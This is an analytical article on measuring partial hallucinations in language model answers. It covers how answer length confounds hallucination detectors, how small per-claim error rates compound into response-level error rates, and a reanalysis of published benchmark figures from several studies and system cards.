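A probe also learns the mistakes in its labels, so if the labels wrongly count long answers as errors, the probe can learn to detect length. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a study of how researchers test detectors, adds that trained detectors often work poorly on subjects outside their training data.

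### Why one score per answer misses a false detail

Perplexity averages over all the tokens in an answer, so it hides a single doubtful word. If every token in a 60-token answer has a probability of 0.95, the perplexity is 1.053. If one token, the birth year, drops to 0.2, the perplexity rises only to 1.080. A second answer with no doubtful token but slightly less predictable wording, at 0.92 per token, has a perplexity of 1.087, so any threshold low enough to catch the doubtful year would also flag this answer. Sequence probability falls with length because each extra token multiplies it by a number below 1, so long answers look uncertain whatever they contain.

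Semantic entropy over whole answers fails for another reason. Two long answers may name the same children and then add different true details. Neither answer implies the other, so the method puts them in separate groups, and the entropy is high even though neither contains an error.

Finding a partial hallucination means ranking the details within one answer by how likely they are to be false, and current confidence scores do this badly. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) tested more than 50 models on six kinds of task with only one correct output, such as multiplying matrices or predicting what a Python function returns. A program marked each small unit of the output, such as one number in a matrix, right or wrong. For many models, confidence scores separated right from wrong units within the same output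 with an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.7, where 0.5 is chance.

Pooling units from all outputs can make a detector look better than this, because the detector may only be separating easy tasks from hard ones. Even in the pooled comparison, scores for whole lines were much more informative than scores for single units. Models that reason before answering made fewer errors, but their confidence scores were worse at ranking correct output above incorrect output. None of these tasks involves factual prose, so the exact figures may not apply to a birth year in a biography.

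### Answers with the false words marked

To train or test a detector of false details, researchers need answers in which people have marked the false words. If people label only the answer as a whole, a detector could flag the wrong detail and still count as correct.

RAGTruth is a large collection of this kind. Niu and colleagues had six models answer questions from retrieved passages, summarise news articles and describe businesses from structured data, which gave 17,790 responses. One response advises scheduling a 3D ultrasound "between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy for the best pictures". The source gives that range for good pictures and 24 to 30 weeks for the best ones, so the annotators marked the phrase as a hallucination. They marked 14,289 spans in total, and 43.1 percent of responses contained at least one. Details that are probably true but missing from the source also count as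 hallucinations, with an extra tag so that other researchers can exclude them.

HalluTruthQA-4K, the Arabic collection, has 2,419 marked spans, with a median length of six words. In one example, a model was asked which chapter of the Qur'an has two places of prostration. It correctly named Surat al-Hajj but gave the verses as 18 and 29 instead of 18 and 77. The annotators marked only "29" because their rule was to mark the shortest text that identifies the error. Bekhouche and colleagues found more than one span in 22.1 percent of the hallucinated responses, so a detector that stops at the first error will often miss another. Mu-SHROOM, a 2025 competition, set a similar span-marking task in several languages.

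People find it harder to agree on where an error is than on whether there is one. Two annotators independently labelled each RAGTruth response, and they agreed on 91.8 percent of responses but only 78.8 percent at the span level. For HalluTruthQA-4K, the experts' and reviewers' spans overlapped with a character-level F1 of 0.88, a score that combines the share of marked text found with the share of flagged text that was correct. The reviewers worked from records the experts had already annotated, which probably raised their agreement.

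Niu and colleagues tested several detectors on RAGTruth, both on whole responses and on the marked words. The scores are F1 out of 100.

| Detector | Whole response | Marked words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, prompted | 52.9 | 12.8 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 58.8 | not tested |
| GPT-4-turbo, prompted | 63.4 | 28.3 |
| Llama-2-13B, trained on RAGTruth | 78.7 | 52.7 |

Even though the prompted and trained models could read the source text, they scored 26 to 40 points lower when they had to find the hallucinated words than when they judged the whole response. GPT-4-turbo found 60.9 percent of the marked text, but more than four fifths of what it flagged was text the annotators had accepted. These models are several generations old, and newer ones would probably score higher. The table is still a good reason not to use a whole-response score as evidence that a detector can find the false detail.

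### Answer length as a detector

A detector can also score well by measuring something that merely accompanies errors. *The Illusion of Progress* tested the simplest candidate, answer length. The researchers asked two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, about 11,600 questions from three public sets and told them to answer as briefly as possible. For each question they took one main answer at low randomness and ten more at high randomness. GPT-4o mini compared the main answer with a reference and labelled it correct, incorrect or refused. The researchers counted refusals as hallucinations.

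The table shows the average AUROC over the three sets with five solved examples in the prompt. The Eigenscore detector compares the model's internal activations across the sampled answers.

| Detector | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Eigenscore | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Average length of the sampled answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
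| Variation in their lengths | 0.751 | 0.610 |

Length does about as well as Eigenscore, and for Mistral it easily beats perplexity. On average, semantic entropy beats all three length measures, although average length matches or narrowly beats it on some question sets. Eigenscore correlates with length at 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, so much of what it detects may be length.

Refusals might explain part of this. A refusal such as "I don't have enough information to answer this question" is much longer than an answer such as "Paris", and Llama refused about 15 percent of the questions when the prompt included examples. But refusals can't explain all of it, because Mistral refused only 11 of the 3,842 TriviaQA questions and the length of a single answer still had an AUROC of 0.729.

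The way researchers label answers matters more. Many earlier tests used ROUGE-L, which scores an answer by the words it shares, in order, with a reference. Suppose the reference has $r$ words and an answer of $L$ words contains all of them in order. The score is then

$$\text{ROUGE-L F1} = \frac{2r}{r + L}$$

A common rule labels an answer a hallucination if it scores below 0.3. When the reference is a single word, every answer of six or more words fails, even if it is entirely true. *The Illusion of Progress* gives the example of a question about when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, with the reference answer "1813". The 12-word response "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813" scores 0.15.

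With such labels, a detector that measures length is partly predicting the labelling rule. For Mistral without examples in the prompt, the length of one answer had an average AUROC of 0.908 with ROUGE labels, higher than any other detector in the comparison. That average fell to 0.644 with labels from GPT-4o mini. The researchers also repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers, which made them longer without adding information. After four repetitions, the AUROC on one question set rose from 0.852 to 0.964.

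Santilli and colleagues found the same problem in a wider test of eight detectors, four models, four question sets and seven ways of labelling. They proved that labelling errors unrelated to a detector's score push every AUROC towards 0.5 without favouring any method. If the errors and the score both depend on length, however, the test can rank a worse detector above a better one. Length, used as a detector, did well under labels based on shared words but came last when language models judged the answers. The language models' judgements also agreed best with human labels on 450 answers.

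The tests are also limited in detecting partial hallucination. The judge in *The Illusion of Progress* compares an answer with a short reference, and one example answer counts as correct even though it adds an actor's role to the actor's name. The judge would probably also accept an answer with the right core and a false addition. The study's link between length and error therefore mostly concerns wrong core answers and may not hold for false added details.

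### The financial answer pairs

*Beyond Binary Detection* (Chen, Zhu and Wang, 2026) reports a much larger difference in length. It compares 15,443 pairs of answers about company filings, each with one hallucinated and one faithful answer to the same question.

| | Hallucinated | Faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 76.5 words | 35.0 words |
| Median length | 67 words | 25 words |
| Shortest quarter | 55 words or fewer | 2 words or fewer |
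| Shortest answer | 28 words | 1 word |
| Contains a digit | 71.1% | 66.9% |

A program that flagged every answer of 28 words or more would catch all the hallucinations and wrongly flag at most half of the faithful answers. It would be right at least 75 percent of the time using length alone. Whether an answer contains a digit barely separates the two groups, but this comparison doesn't measure how often the numbers are wrong.

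The pairs come from *PHANTOM* (Ji, Seyler and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that matches hallucinated answers with correct ones. According to Chen and colleagues, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote both kinds, and experts checked a subset. The hallucinations are not mistakes that the model made while trying to answer. A quarter of the correct answers are one or two words copied or condensed from the filing, while every hallucinated answer is at least a long sentence. The difference may therefore come from how the model was prompted to write each kind.

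The 15,443 pairs are also not independent observations. PHANTOM places each original passage in longer and longer stretches of filing text, up to 30,000 tokens, and moves it to the beginning, middle or end. The question and its two answers can stay the same throughout, so one long invented answer may count many times.

Chen and colleagues' second experiment supports the view that the length of a hallucinated answer depends on how the model was asked to write it. They had a model write nine specified kinds of hallucination. Those with a changed number or name averaged 47 to 52 words, while those in PHANTOM's original style and those with faulty reasoning averaged 87 to 89. The figure of 76.5 words therefore can't be taken as the typical length of a hallucinated answer.

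In the same experiment, a detector based on a language model missed 6.8 percent of the answers with a changed number but 26.4 percent of those with an unsupported inference, which typically followed an otherwise intact answer. An improved version correctly classified 95.6 percent of all the test answers. But about 89 percent of those answers were hallucinated, so flagging every answer would have scored about 89 percent. The new prompt also supplied the correct answer for comparison.

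### Three explanations for the link with length

Longer answers may contain more errors because they contain more statements. In HalluTruthQA-4K, 20.2 percent of answers with at most five words contain a hallucination, compared with 59.3 percent of those with 16 to 30 words. The rate then stops rising and is 56.1 percent for answers of more than 60 words. Part of the early rise comes from the labelling rule, under which one false detail makes the whole answer a hallucination. In RAGTruth, hallucinations also tend to come near the end of answers and news summaries, which is consistent with models becoming less reliable as they write.

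Amit and colleagues tried to separate the effect of length from that of earlier mistakes. In a task where each letter of a DNA sequence has a fixed partner, they changed earlier letters in a model's output from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, and had the model write a later letter again. Earlier errors made a new error more likely. At the same level of earlier errors, longer outputs were still less accurate, but 95 percent of this decline happened within about the first 67 letters. The researchers edited the earlier letters but did not set the length, so the finding about length relies on statistical adjustment and is weaker evidence of cause.

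Uncertainty could instead make answers both longer and less accurate. A model that doesn't know a date may write more to avoid stating it, and a difficult question may need more explanation. In HalluTruthQA-4K, the hallucination rate is 42.5 percent for questions of at most five words and 77.7 percent for questions of more than 20 words, so difficulty probably accounts for some of the link between answer length and hallucination. *The Illusion of Progress* suggests that errors can also make answers longer, as a model adds material to keep a wrong answer coherent.

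Gabriel and Wang's length control is relevant to this explanation. They first found that longer answers had slightly lower first-token confidence, with correlations between −0.11 and −0.25. When they controlled for whether the answer was correct, the correlation on PopQA fell almost to zero, between −0.02 and −0.04. On TriviaQA it was still −0.18 for Llama and −0.17 for Mistral, but only −0.05 for Qwen.

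Among PopQA answers matched for correctness, then, the less confident ones were hardly any longer. This is some evidence that uncertainty isn't the main cause of length in PopQA, though the TriviaQA results leave room for a small effect. The control serves its purpose reasonably well, which was to show that the detector isn't just measuring length, but it doesn't show whether length predicts errors once confidence is held constant. It also covers only confidence in the first token of short answers, so it can't rule out that uncertainty about a later detail makes a model write more.

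The third explanation is that the labels or the data create the link. Relabelling the same answers tests whether the labels do. Switching from ROUGE to a language model judge removed about two thirds of length's advantage over guessing for Mistral without examples in the prompt, but only about a tenth for Llama with examples. Bad labels therefore account for much of the link in some tests and very little in others. Relabelling wouldn't help with the financial pairs, because a model was asked to write the hallucinated answers. That test needs answers that models wrote in ordinary use.

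To separate all three explanations, researchers have to set the answer length themselves. They can ask a model the same question at several randomly assigned lengths, so that neither difficulty nor uncertainty determines how much it writes. If the long answers still contain more errors, and a human check at each length confirms the labels, then asking for longer answers caused the additional errors. To test the effect of uncertainty, researchers can keep the length fixed and compare questions on which the model is more and less confident.

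Tests of detectors usually use existing answers, so researchers can't assign their lengths. The closest substitute is to compare right and wrong answers of equal length. A detector that measured only length would then have an AUROC of 0.5, and a higher score would have to come from another signal.

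## How small error rates add up over a long answer

A longer answer can contain more errors because it makes more claims, even if the model is equally accurate throughout. Before concluding that a model becomes less reliable as it writes, researchers need to distinguish between the number of errors in an answer, the chance that it contains any error, and the share of its claims that are wrong.

### Three effects of length

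Let $n$ be the number of claims in an answer and $p$ the claim error rate, which is the share of all claims, pooled over many answers, that a checker judges wrong. The expected number of errors is

$$E = np$$

Suppose errors are independent, so that one wrong claim makes another neither more nor less likely. Each claim is right with probability $1-p$, and a fully correct answer needs all $n$ to be right. The chance of at least one error is therefore

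$$R = 1-(1-p)^n$$

The response error rate, $R$, is the share of answers that contain at least one wrong claim. The table shows the three quantities for a model that gets 2 percent of its claims wrong at every answer length.

| Claims in the answer ($n$) | Expected errors ($np$) | Chance of at least one error ($R$) | Claim error rate ($p$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | 9.6% | 2% |
| 20 | 0.4 | 33.2% | 2% |
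| 50 | 1.0 | 63.6% | 2% |

Going from 5 claims to 50 multiplies the expected number of errors by ten and the chance of at least one error by nearly seven, even though the model is no less accurate on each claim. Expected errors keep growing in proportion to length, while the chance of at least one error levels off as it approaches 100 percent. The error rate per claim, $p$, might also rise with length, but only experiments that vary the length can show whether it does.

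With an error rate of 2 percent per claim, an answer with 35 or more claims is more likely than not to contain an error. For nine in ten 50-claim answers to be free of errors, the rate would have to be about 0.2 percent.

Most of this added risk is a risk of partial hallucination. If the core answer is a single claim that is wrong with probability $c$, and the other $n-1$ claims are added details, the chance of a partial hallucination is

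$$(1-c)\left(1-(1-p)^{n-1}\right)$$

An answer with only one claim can't be partially hallucinated. If the core claim is right 95 percent of the time at any length, and each detail has an independent 2 percent chance of being wrong, the chance of a correct core with at least one wrong detail is 7.4 percent for an answer with 5 claims, 30.3 percent for 20 and 59.7 percent for 50.

### How clustering changes the total

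Errors are probably not independent. A model is likely to get several details wrong about a person who rarely appears in its training data, but it may make no errors about a famous person. One mistake can also lead to others, as Amit and colleagues found when they planted errors in a model's output.

In the next table, the overall claim error rate is still 2 percent, but the errors are distributed differently among answers. In the middle column, nine answers in ten have an error rate of 1 percent and the tenth has a rate of 11 percent. In the last column, nine in ten have no errors and the tenth has a rate of 20 percent.

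| Claims | Chance of an error: same 2% rate in every answer | 1% in most answers, 11% in a tenth | 0% in most answers, 20% in a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.6% | 8.8% | 6.7% |
| 20 | 33.2% | 25.4% | 9.9% |
| 50 | 63.6% | 45.5% | 10.0% |

The expected number of errors is the same across each row. Clustering puts more of them in the same answers and so leaves more answers clean. If $m$ is the average number of errors in the answers that have any, then

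$$R = \frac{np}{m}$$

For 50 claims, $m$ is about 1.6 in the first case, 2.2 in the second and 10 in the third. In the third case, going from 20 claims to 50 hardly changes the response error rate, because nearly all the bad answers already contain an error by 20 claims. The extra claims mostly add more errors to those same answers.

If errors aren't assumed to be independent, $p$ and $n$ set only wide limits on the response error rate. When every answer has $n$ claims, the lowest possible rate is $p$, which occurs if every wrong claim is in an answer that is wrong throughout. The highest is $np$ (or 100 percent, if $np$ is above 1), which occurs if the errors are spread over as many answers as possible. With 50 claims per answer and a claim error rate of 2 percent, the response error rate could be anywhere from 2 to 100 percent.

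### The GPT-5 figures

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report published with the model, gives both kinds of rate for prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. A grading model with web access checked each response for major and minor factual errors. The table shows the measurements from OpenAI's chart alongside the response error rate expected if errors were independent.

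| Model | Incorrect claims | Correct claims per response | Predicted: responses with any error | Measured: responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 7.2 | 29% | 4.8% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 7.7 | 70% | 22.0% |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 5.9 | 48% | 11.6% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 6.8 | 66% | 20.6% |

If every claim was either correct or incorrect, gpt-5-thinking made $7.2/0.955 \approx 7.5$ claims per response, and the predicted share of responses with at least one incorrect claim is $1-0.955^{7.5}$, or about 29 percent. The same calculation for o3 gives 8.8 claims and 70 percent.

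The measured rates are only a sixth to a third of the predictions, mainly because the claim error rate includes minor errors, while a response counts as wrong only if it contains a major one. This difference could explain the whole gap. If errors were independent, about one in seven of gpt-5-thinking's errors would have to be major to produce the measured 4.8 percent, and about one in five for each of the other models, which are plausible shares.

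Clustering and differences in length could also explain part of the gap. The prediction assumes every response has the average number of claims, but a mixture of very short and very long responses has a lower response error rate than responses that all have the average length. These figures aren't enough to separate the three explanations. Measuring the share of responses with an error of any size would at least remove the difference in definition.

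The definition also affects the comparison between models. From o3 to gpt-5-thinking, the claim error rate fell by 65 percent and the share of responses with a major error fell by 78 percent. If errors were independent, the share of responses with any error would have fallen by only 58 percent, from 70 percent to 29 percent. The larger measured fall suggests that major errors declined faster than minor ones, although a change in how errors cluster within responses could have the same effect.

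For prompts that call for long answers, OpenAI reports only the claim error rate. With browsing enabled, that rate was no more than 1 percent for gpt-5-thinking on two sets of LongFact prompts and on the biographies from FActScore, according to OpenAI's chart. If errors were independent, a 1 percent rate would mean that 39.5 percent of answers with 50 claims contained at least one mistake.

Mistakes by the grader add up in the same way. A grader that wrongly rejected 1 percent of correct claims would flag 39.5 percent of flawless 50-claim answers. When people independently assessed claims that OpenAI's grader had extracted, they agreed with the grader on 75 percent of them. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did. That is reassuring about missed errors, but an accurate response error rate for long answers also requires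 a very low rate of false alarms.

### Later OpenAI models

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reports that 6.1 percent of the model's ChatGPT answers contained at least one error when it could search the web, down from 8.8 percent for GPT-5.1. That is a relative drop of about 30 percent. Without search, the rate fell only from 12.7 to 12.0 percent. According to a note in the post, the error rate per claim is far lower because most responses contain many claims.

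OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published the same day, reports that with browsing, less than 1 percent of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims were wrong in each of five fields, including law and finance. The two results are compatible, since a claim error rate of 0.5 percent would produce a response error rate of about 6 percent in answers with 13 claims. Someone who read only one of the two documents could think the model was wrong about one time in a hundred or one time in sixteen, depending on which one it was.

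When OpenAI launched GPT-5.4 in March 2026, it compared the model with GPT-5.2 on prompts for which users had flagged factual errors. Individual claims were 33 percent less likely to be false, but full responses were only 18 percent less likely to contain any error. Simple numbers can reproduce this difference. Suppose the older model got 5 percent of claims wrong in answers with 30 claims:

$$1-0.95^{30} = 78.5\% \qquad\qquad 1-0.9665^{30} = 64.0\%$$

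Cutting the claim error rate by 33 percent, to 3.35 percent, lowers the response error rate by 18.5 percent. The older model's answers would have averaged 1.5 errors each, so an answer with one error removed would often still contain another.

An error rate of 10 percent with 15 claims, or 2 percent with 75 claims, gives nearly the same result, so this example doesn't show that GPT-5.2 made errors in 5 percent of its claims. A change in length could also produce this result. If few answers had more than one error, the response error rate would be close to $np$, and about 22 percent more claims would turn a 33 percent improvement per claim into an 18 percent improvement per response.

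OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that, on a similar set of prompts, GPT-5.5's claims were 23 percent more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its responses contained an error only 3 percent less often. OpenAI attributes the difference to GPT-5.5 making more claims per response. Taken literally, the 23 percent figure would mean that at most 81 percent of GPT-5.4's claims were correct. OpenAI more likely means that GPT-5.5's claims were 23 percent less likely to be false, which would match how it described GPT-5.4.

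On that reading, if GPT-5.4 wrote 30 claims with an error rate of 3.35 percent per claim, GPT-5.5 would have an error rate of 2.58 percent per claim. For its response error rate to be only 3 percent lower, GPT-5.5 would have to write about 37 claims. Its average answer would then contain 0.96 errors, compared with 1.01 for GPT-5.4, so the seven extra claims would offset most of the reduction in errors.

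The prompts in these comparisons may also favour the newer model. The blogger thezvi notes in *GPT 5.5* that earlier models are known to have failed on them. A new model with the same overall error rate could still do better on these prompts, because some of its errors would occur on others.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the August update, covers three sets of prompts: conversations that depend heavily on facts, errors flagged by users, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. OpenAI chose prompts that models are likely to hallucinate on, and warns that the results do not show how often errors occur in ordinary use. The grader recorded the share of claims with an error and the share of responses with at least one error of any severity. Compared with GPT-5.5 Instant, GPT-5.6 Sol reduced factual error rates by roughly 60 percent on all three sets. GPT-5.6 Luna,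 a smaller model, reduced them by over 60 percent on the medical, legal and financial questions and by about 30 percent on the other two sets.

A 60 percent reduction in the claim error rate does not necessarily reduce the response error rate by 60 percent. In answers with 30 claims, lowering the claim error rate from 5 to 2 percent would lower the response error rate from 78.5 to 45.5 percent, a reduction of 42 percent. The two rates could fall by the same proportion if few answers contained more than one error to begin with, or if answers became shorter. On HealthBench, a separate test of health advice, Sol's responses averaged 1,514 characters, compared with 1,922 for GPT-5.5 Instant. On the professional version of the test, Sol's responses were slightly longer than GPT-5.5 Instant's.

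OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures whether a response contains any error and whether it repeats a specific error that a user had flagged. Astra did substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the first measure and significantly better on the second, with the largest improvements at the fastest settings. A model can improve on the first measure by making fewer claims as well as by making more accurate ones. The second depends less on length because it tracks a single mistake, although a model could also avoid that mistake by leaving out the detail. Astra and Sol wrote health answers of almost the same length, which is weak evidence that brevity wasn't the main reason for the improvement.

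Reports on GPT-6.2, released in November 2026, are less favourable. The Chinese technology outlet 极客公园, in *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), contrasts its strong benchmark results with developers' complaints about instability and more hallucination. These complaints could reflect less accurate claims or longer answers with the same error rate per claim.

Some published hallucination rates measure none of the three quantities. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5 had a hallucination rate of 86 percent on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from Artificial Analysis, but also the highest accuracy of any model, 57 percent. The newsletter writer karozieminski explains that the 86 percent is a share of the questions the model did not answer correctly. On those questions it usually guessed instead of declining to answer, so it gave wrong answers to about 37 percent of all questions.

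The choice of denominator can more than double the reported rate for the same answers. On SimpleQA without web access, gpt-5-thinking answered 55 percent of questions correctly and 40 percent incorrectly. OpenAI reports the latter as the model's hallucination rate, but the rate would be 89 percent under the AA-Omniscience definition. Neither rate can be used as $p$ in the formulas above, because both describe whole answers to short questions.

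### Contradictions in long stories

*Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested much longer outputs. It gave models 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words and counted the places where a story contradicted itself. In one story, a patient is Michael Johnson in his file but Robert Wilson on his identification card. These are consistency errors rather than false statements about the world, so their frequency is a poor guide to error rates in factual answers. They are still useful for studying how the number of errors grows with length.

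The number of contradictions rose roughly in proportion to story length. The correlation was very strong for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp (0.973) and weaker for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.478). A constant error rate would produce this kind of rise, so more contradictions in longer stories do not by themselves mean that a model becomes less consistent.

A plain count penalises models that write more, so Li and colleagues also calculated contradictions per 10,000 words. The table shows four of the models they tested. LongWriter-Zero was trained specifically to write long texts.

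| Model | Average words | Contradictions per story | Contradictions per 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1,241 | 0.09 | 0.711 |
| GPT-5 | 9,050 | 0.09 | 0.113 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8,929 | 0.37 | 0.520 |
| LongWriter-Zero | 13,393 | 0.53 | 0.669 |

GPT-4o and GPT-5 have the same number of contradictions per story, but GPT-5 wrote seven times as much, so its rate per word is less than a sixth of GPT-4o's. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has four times as many contradictions per story as GPT-4o but a lower rate per word. Ranking by total errors would put GPT-4o level with the best model in the study, mostly because its stories were shorter than requested.

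The averages also give some evidence about whether the rate changes with length. The last column averages the rates of individual stories, so a contradiction in a short story counts for more than one in a long story. Dividing Claude Sonnet 4.5's total contradictions by its total words gives about 0.41 per 10,000 words, compared with 0.520 in the table. The first figure can be lower only if the model's shorter stories tended to have higher rates than its longer ones. The difference is larger for LongWriter-Zero, at about 0.40 compared with 0.669. For these models, the rate of detected contradictions did not rise with length and may have fallen.

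This evidence is limited because the models chose how much to write, and a few very short, faulty stories could raise the average rate. The checker also found only 550 of 1,000 planted errors in a test, though two professional novelists found only 171. If the checker misses a larger share of contradictions in longer stories, where the conflicting passages may be thousands of words apart, the true number could rise faster than length.

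The study also has some evidence that errors cluster. Stories with more contradictions in factual details also tended to have more in characterisation (a correlation of 0.304) and in the rules of the fictional world (0.255). Li and colleagues suggest that these errors have a common cause. But they calculated the correlations across all the models' stories. Long stories by weak models tend to have more errors of every kind, so length and overall ability could account for part of the correlations. Comparing stories of equal length by the same model would better test whether one contradiction makes another more likely.

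## Wordier and terser models compared on short questions

If every added detail carries some risk of error, models that write longer answers to short questions should produce more partial hallucinations. HalluScore's data can test this because its annotators recorded partial hallucinations separately from wrong core answers for each of 17 models.

### Questions chosen to provoke hallucination

Alansari and Luqman chose questions that models get wrong. They tested the 17 models on 1,153 checked questions and kept the 327 on which at least three models hallucinated. They then wrote 500 more, aimed at weaknesses they had noticed, such as false premises, misleading numbers and little-known facts. One question in the final set of 827 asks what year the singer Mohammed Abdu performed with Umm Kulthum, though the two never sang together. About 44 percent of the questions have this kind of misleading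 wording. Many others are plain, such as one asking what year Theodor Bilharz discovered the schistosomiasis worm (1851). The correct answers average 3.4 words.

This selection probably lowers the measured rate of partial hallucination. Under HalluScore's labelling rule, adding a false detail to an answer doesn't change its label. If the selection followed that rule, it removed any question that nearly every model answered correctly, even if many of them added false details.

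The 17 models include four built for Arabic, eight multilingual ones and five designed to reason before answering. Alansari and Luqman instructed each model in Arabic to answer realistically, briefly and without additional details. For models they ran through outside services, they also adjusted settings such as the maximum length to discourage long answers. People then compared every answer with the verified one. In *Evaluating and Detecting LLMs Hallucination in Arabic Question Answering*, a master's thesis that includes the study, Alansari reports 14,059 annotated responses, or 827 per model.

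The table gives the published results for nine of the models, from the wordiest to the tersest. Noon is one of the Arabic models.

| Model | Mean answer length (words) | Factual hallucination | Partial hallucination, as printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 24.55 | 33.01% | 0.03 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 21.91 | 57.68% | 0.03 |
| Grok 4 | 13.85 | 65.42% | 0.04 |
| Noon | 12.22 | 85.01% | 0.01 |
| Qwen3 235B | 11.35 | 59.49% | 0.01 |
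| Qwen3 80B | 9.52 | 61.43% | 0.03 |
| GPT-5 | 7.90 | 25.15% | 0.01 |
| Grok 4 Fast (reasoning) | 6.78 | 52.96% | 0.01 |
| o3 | 5.20 | 80.05% | 0.00 |

Alansari and Luqman found more partial hallucinations in Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet, which wrote long answers with few factual hallucinations, than in o3 and GPT-5, which wrote short ones. They conclude that wordiness may make a model more likely to add unsupported details. They also conclude that partial hallucination is rare, generally below 0.05 percent, and that models therefore tend to be either fully right or fully wrong.

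### Recalculating the rates

The figures for partial hallucination can't be percentages, although the column heading has a percent sign. One answer out of 827 is 0.12 percent, so no model could have a rate of 0.01 or 0.04 percent. The values make sense as proportions, meaning rates of roughly 0 to 4 percent. If so, the 17 models together gave about 240 partially hallucinated answers, and partial hallucination was uncommon on these questions but not negligible.

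The rates also have an unsuitable denominator for comparing models. Only an answer with a correct core can be partially hallucinated, and the share of such answers varies widely. Grok 4 gave a factual hallucination in 65 percent of its answers, so it had far fewer chances to spoil a correct answer than GPT-5 did. Dividing by the share of answers without a factual hallucination corrects for most of this difference. For Grok 4 the result is

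$$\frac{0.04}{1-0.6542} = 0.116$$

or about 12 percent. The next table applies the same correction to the other models. Because the published proportions have only two decimal places, each one fits a range of possible counts, and the last column gives the corrected rates at the two ends of that range.

| Model | Answers without a factual hallucination | Possible number of partial hallucinations | Corrected rate | Range due to rounding |
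|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 554 | 21–28 | 4.5% | 3.8–5.1% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 350 | 21–28 | 7.1% | 6.0–8.0% |
| Grok 4 | 286 | 29–37 | 11.6% | 10.1–12.9% |
| Noon | 124 | 5–12 | 6.7% | 4.0–9.7% |
| Qwen3 235B | 335 | 5–12 | 2.5% | 1.5–3.6% |
| Qwen3 80B | 319 | 21–28 | 7.8% | 6.6–8.8% |
| GPT-5 | 619 | 5–12 | 1.3% | 0.8–1.9% |
| Grok 4 Fast (reasoning) | 389 | 5–12 | 2.1% | 1.3–3.1% |
| o3 | 165 | 0–4 | 0% | 0–2.4% |

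The correction changes the order of the models. Claude Opus, the wordiest, falls below Qwen3 80B, whose answers were less than half as long. Noon moves from the low end to the middle. The zero for o3 is uncertain, because only about 165 of its answers could have contained a partial hallucination, and up to four of them may have.

Across all 17 models, the correlation between mean answer length and the published partial rate is about 0.68, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.30 to 0.88. After the correction it drops to about 0.39, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.73, so the data are compatible with no relationship. Alansari and Luqman do not report these correlations, which are calculated from rounded figures. If every rounding error fell in the least favourable direction, the corrected correlation would be close to zero, and if every one fell in the most favourable direction, it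 would exceed 0.6.

The raw correlation is higher partly because the wordier models tended to get the core answer right more often, which gave them more answers that could become partially hallucinated, regardless of their tendency to embellish. Length and factual hallucination have a correlation of −0.37 across the 17 models, though with so few models that could be chance.

The corrected rates are still too low for some models. Refusals and cautiously worded wrong answers, which HalluScore does not count as hallucinations, remain in the denominator even though they have no correct core. Answers that misread the question can remain there too, because annotators recorded that fault under a separate faithfulness label. They applied that label to less than 4 percent of answers for most models, but to 13.3 percent of Noon's. If none of Noon's answers had both labels, only about 14 would have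 had neither, which is too few for its corrected rate to mean much.

Answer length alone could account for the difference in rates between some pairs of models but not others. Claude Opus's corrected rate is 3.4 times GPT-5's and its answers are 3.1 times as long, which is about what a constant risk per word would produce. But Grok 4's rate is nearly nine times GPT-5's, though its answers are less than twice as long. Neither rounding nor the small number of cases can plausibly explain why Grok 4 has a much higher rate than Claude Opus, whose answers are far longer.

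Comparing models from the same company probably removes some differences other than length. Grok 4 wrote twice as many words as Grok 4 Fast and had about five times its corrected rate, which supports the link with length. But the terser of the two Qwen3 models had the higher rate, at 7.8 percent against 2.5 percent for the wordier one. Claude Opus (24.55 words, 4.5 percent) and Claude Sonnet (21.65 words, 4.7 percent) are too similar to test the link.

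### What else differs between the models

A model's knowledge affects the accuracy of both its core answers and its added details. GPT-5 had the lowest factual hallucination rate of the 17 models, so its details were probably more accurate as well. Its low partial hallucination rate could come from knowing more, writing less, or both. Training also affects which details a model adds, so two models with the same mean answer length can differ in their risk of error. One may restate the question in a full sentence, which adds hardly any risk, while another may use the same number of words to give a date and a place.

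The choice of questions can matter much more than length. Fanar, one of the four Arabic models in HalluScore, also wrote all the answers in HalluTruthQA-4K. Its answers there averaged about 31 words (36.15 for hallucinated answers and 26.79 for the others), according to figures from Bekhouche and colleagues, compared with 10.87 words in HalluScore. Yet it hallucinated in 44.7 percent of its HalluTruthQA-4K answers and gave a factual hallucination in 79.3 percent of its HalluScore answers. This understates the difference, because only the HalluTruthQA-4K figure includes partial hallucinations. HalluScore's questions were selected for their difficulty, which evidently had a larger effect than the threefold difference in length.

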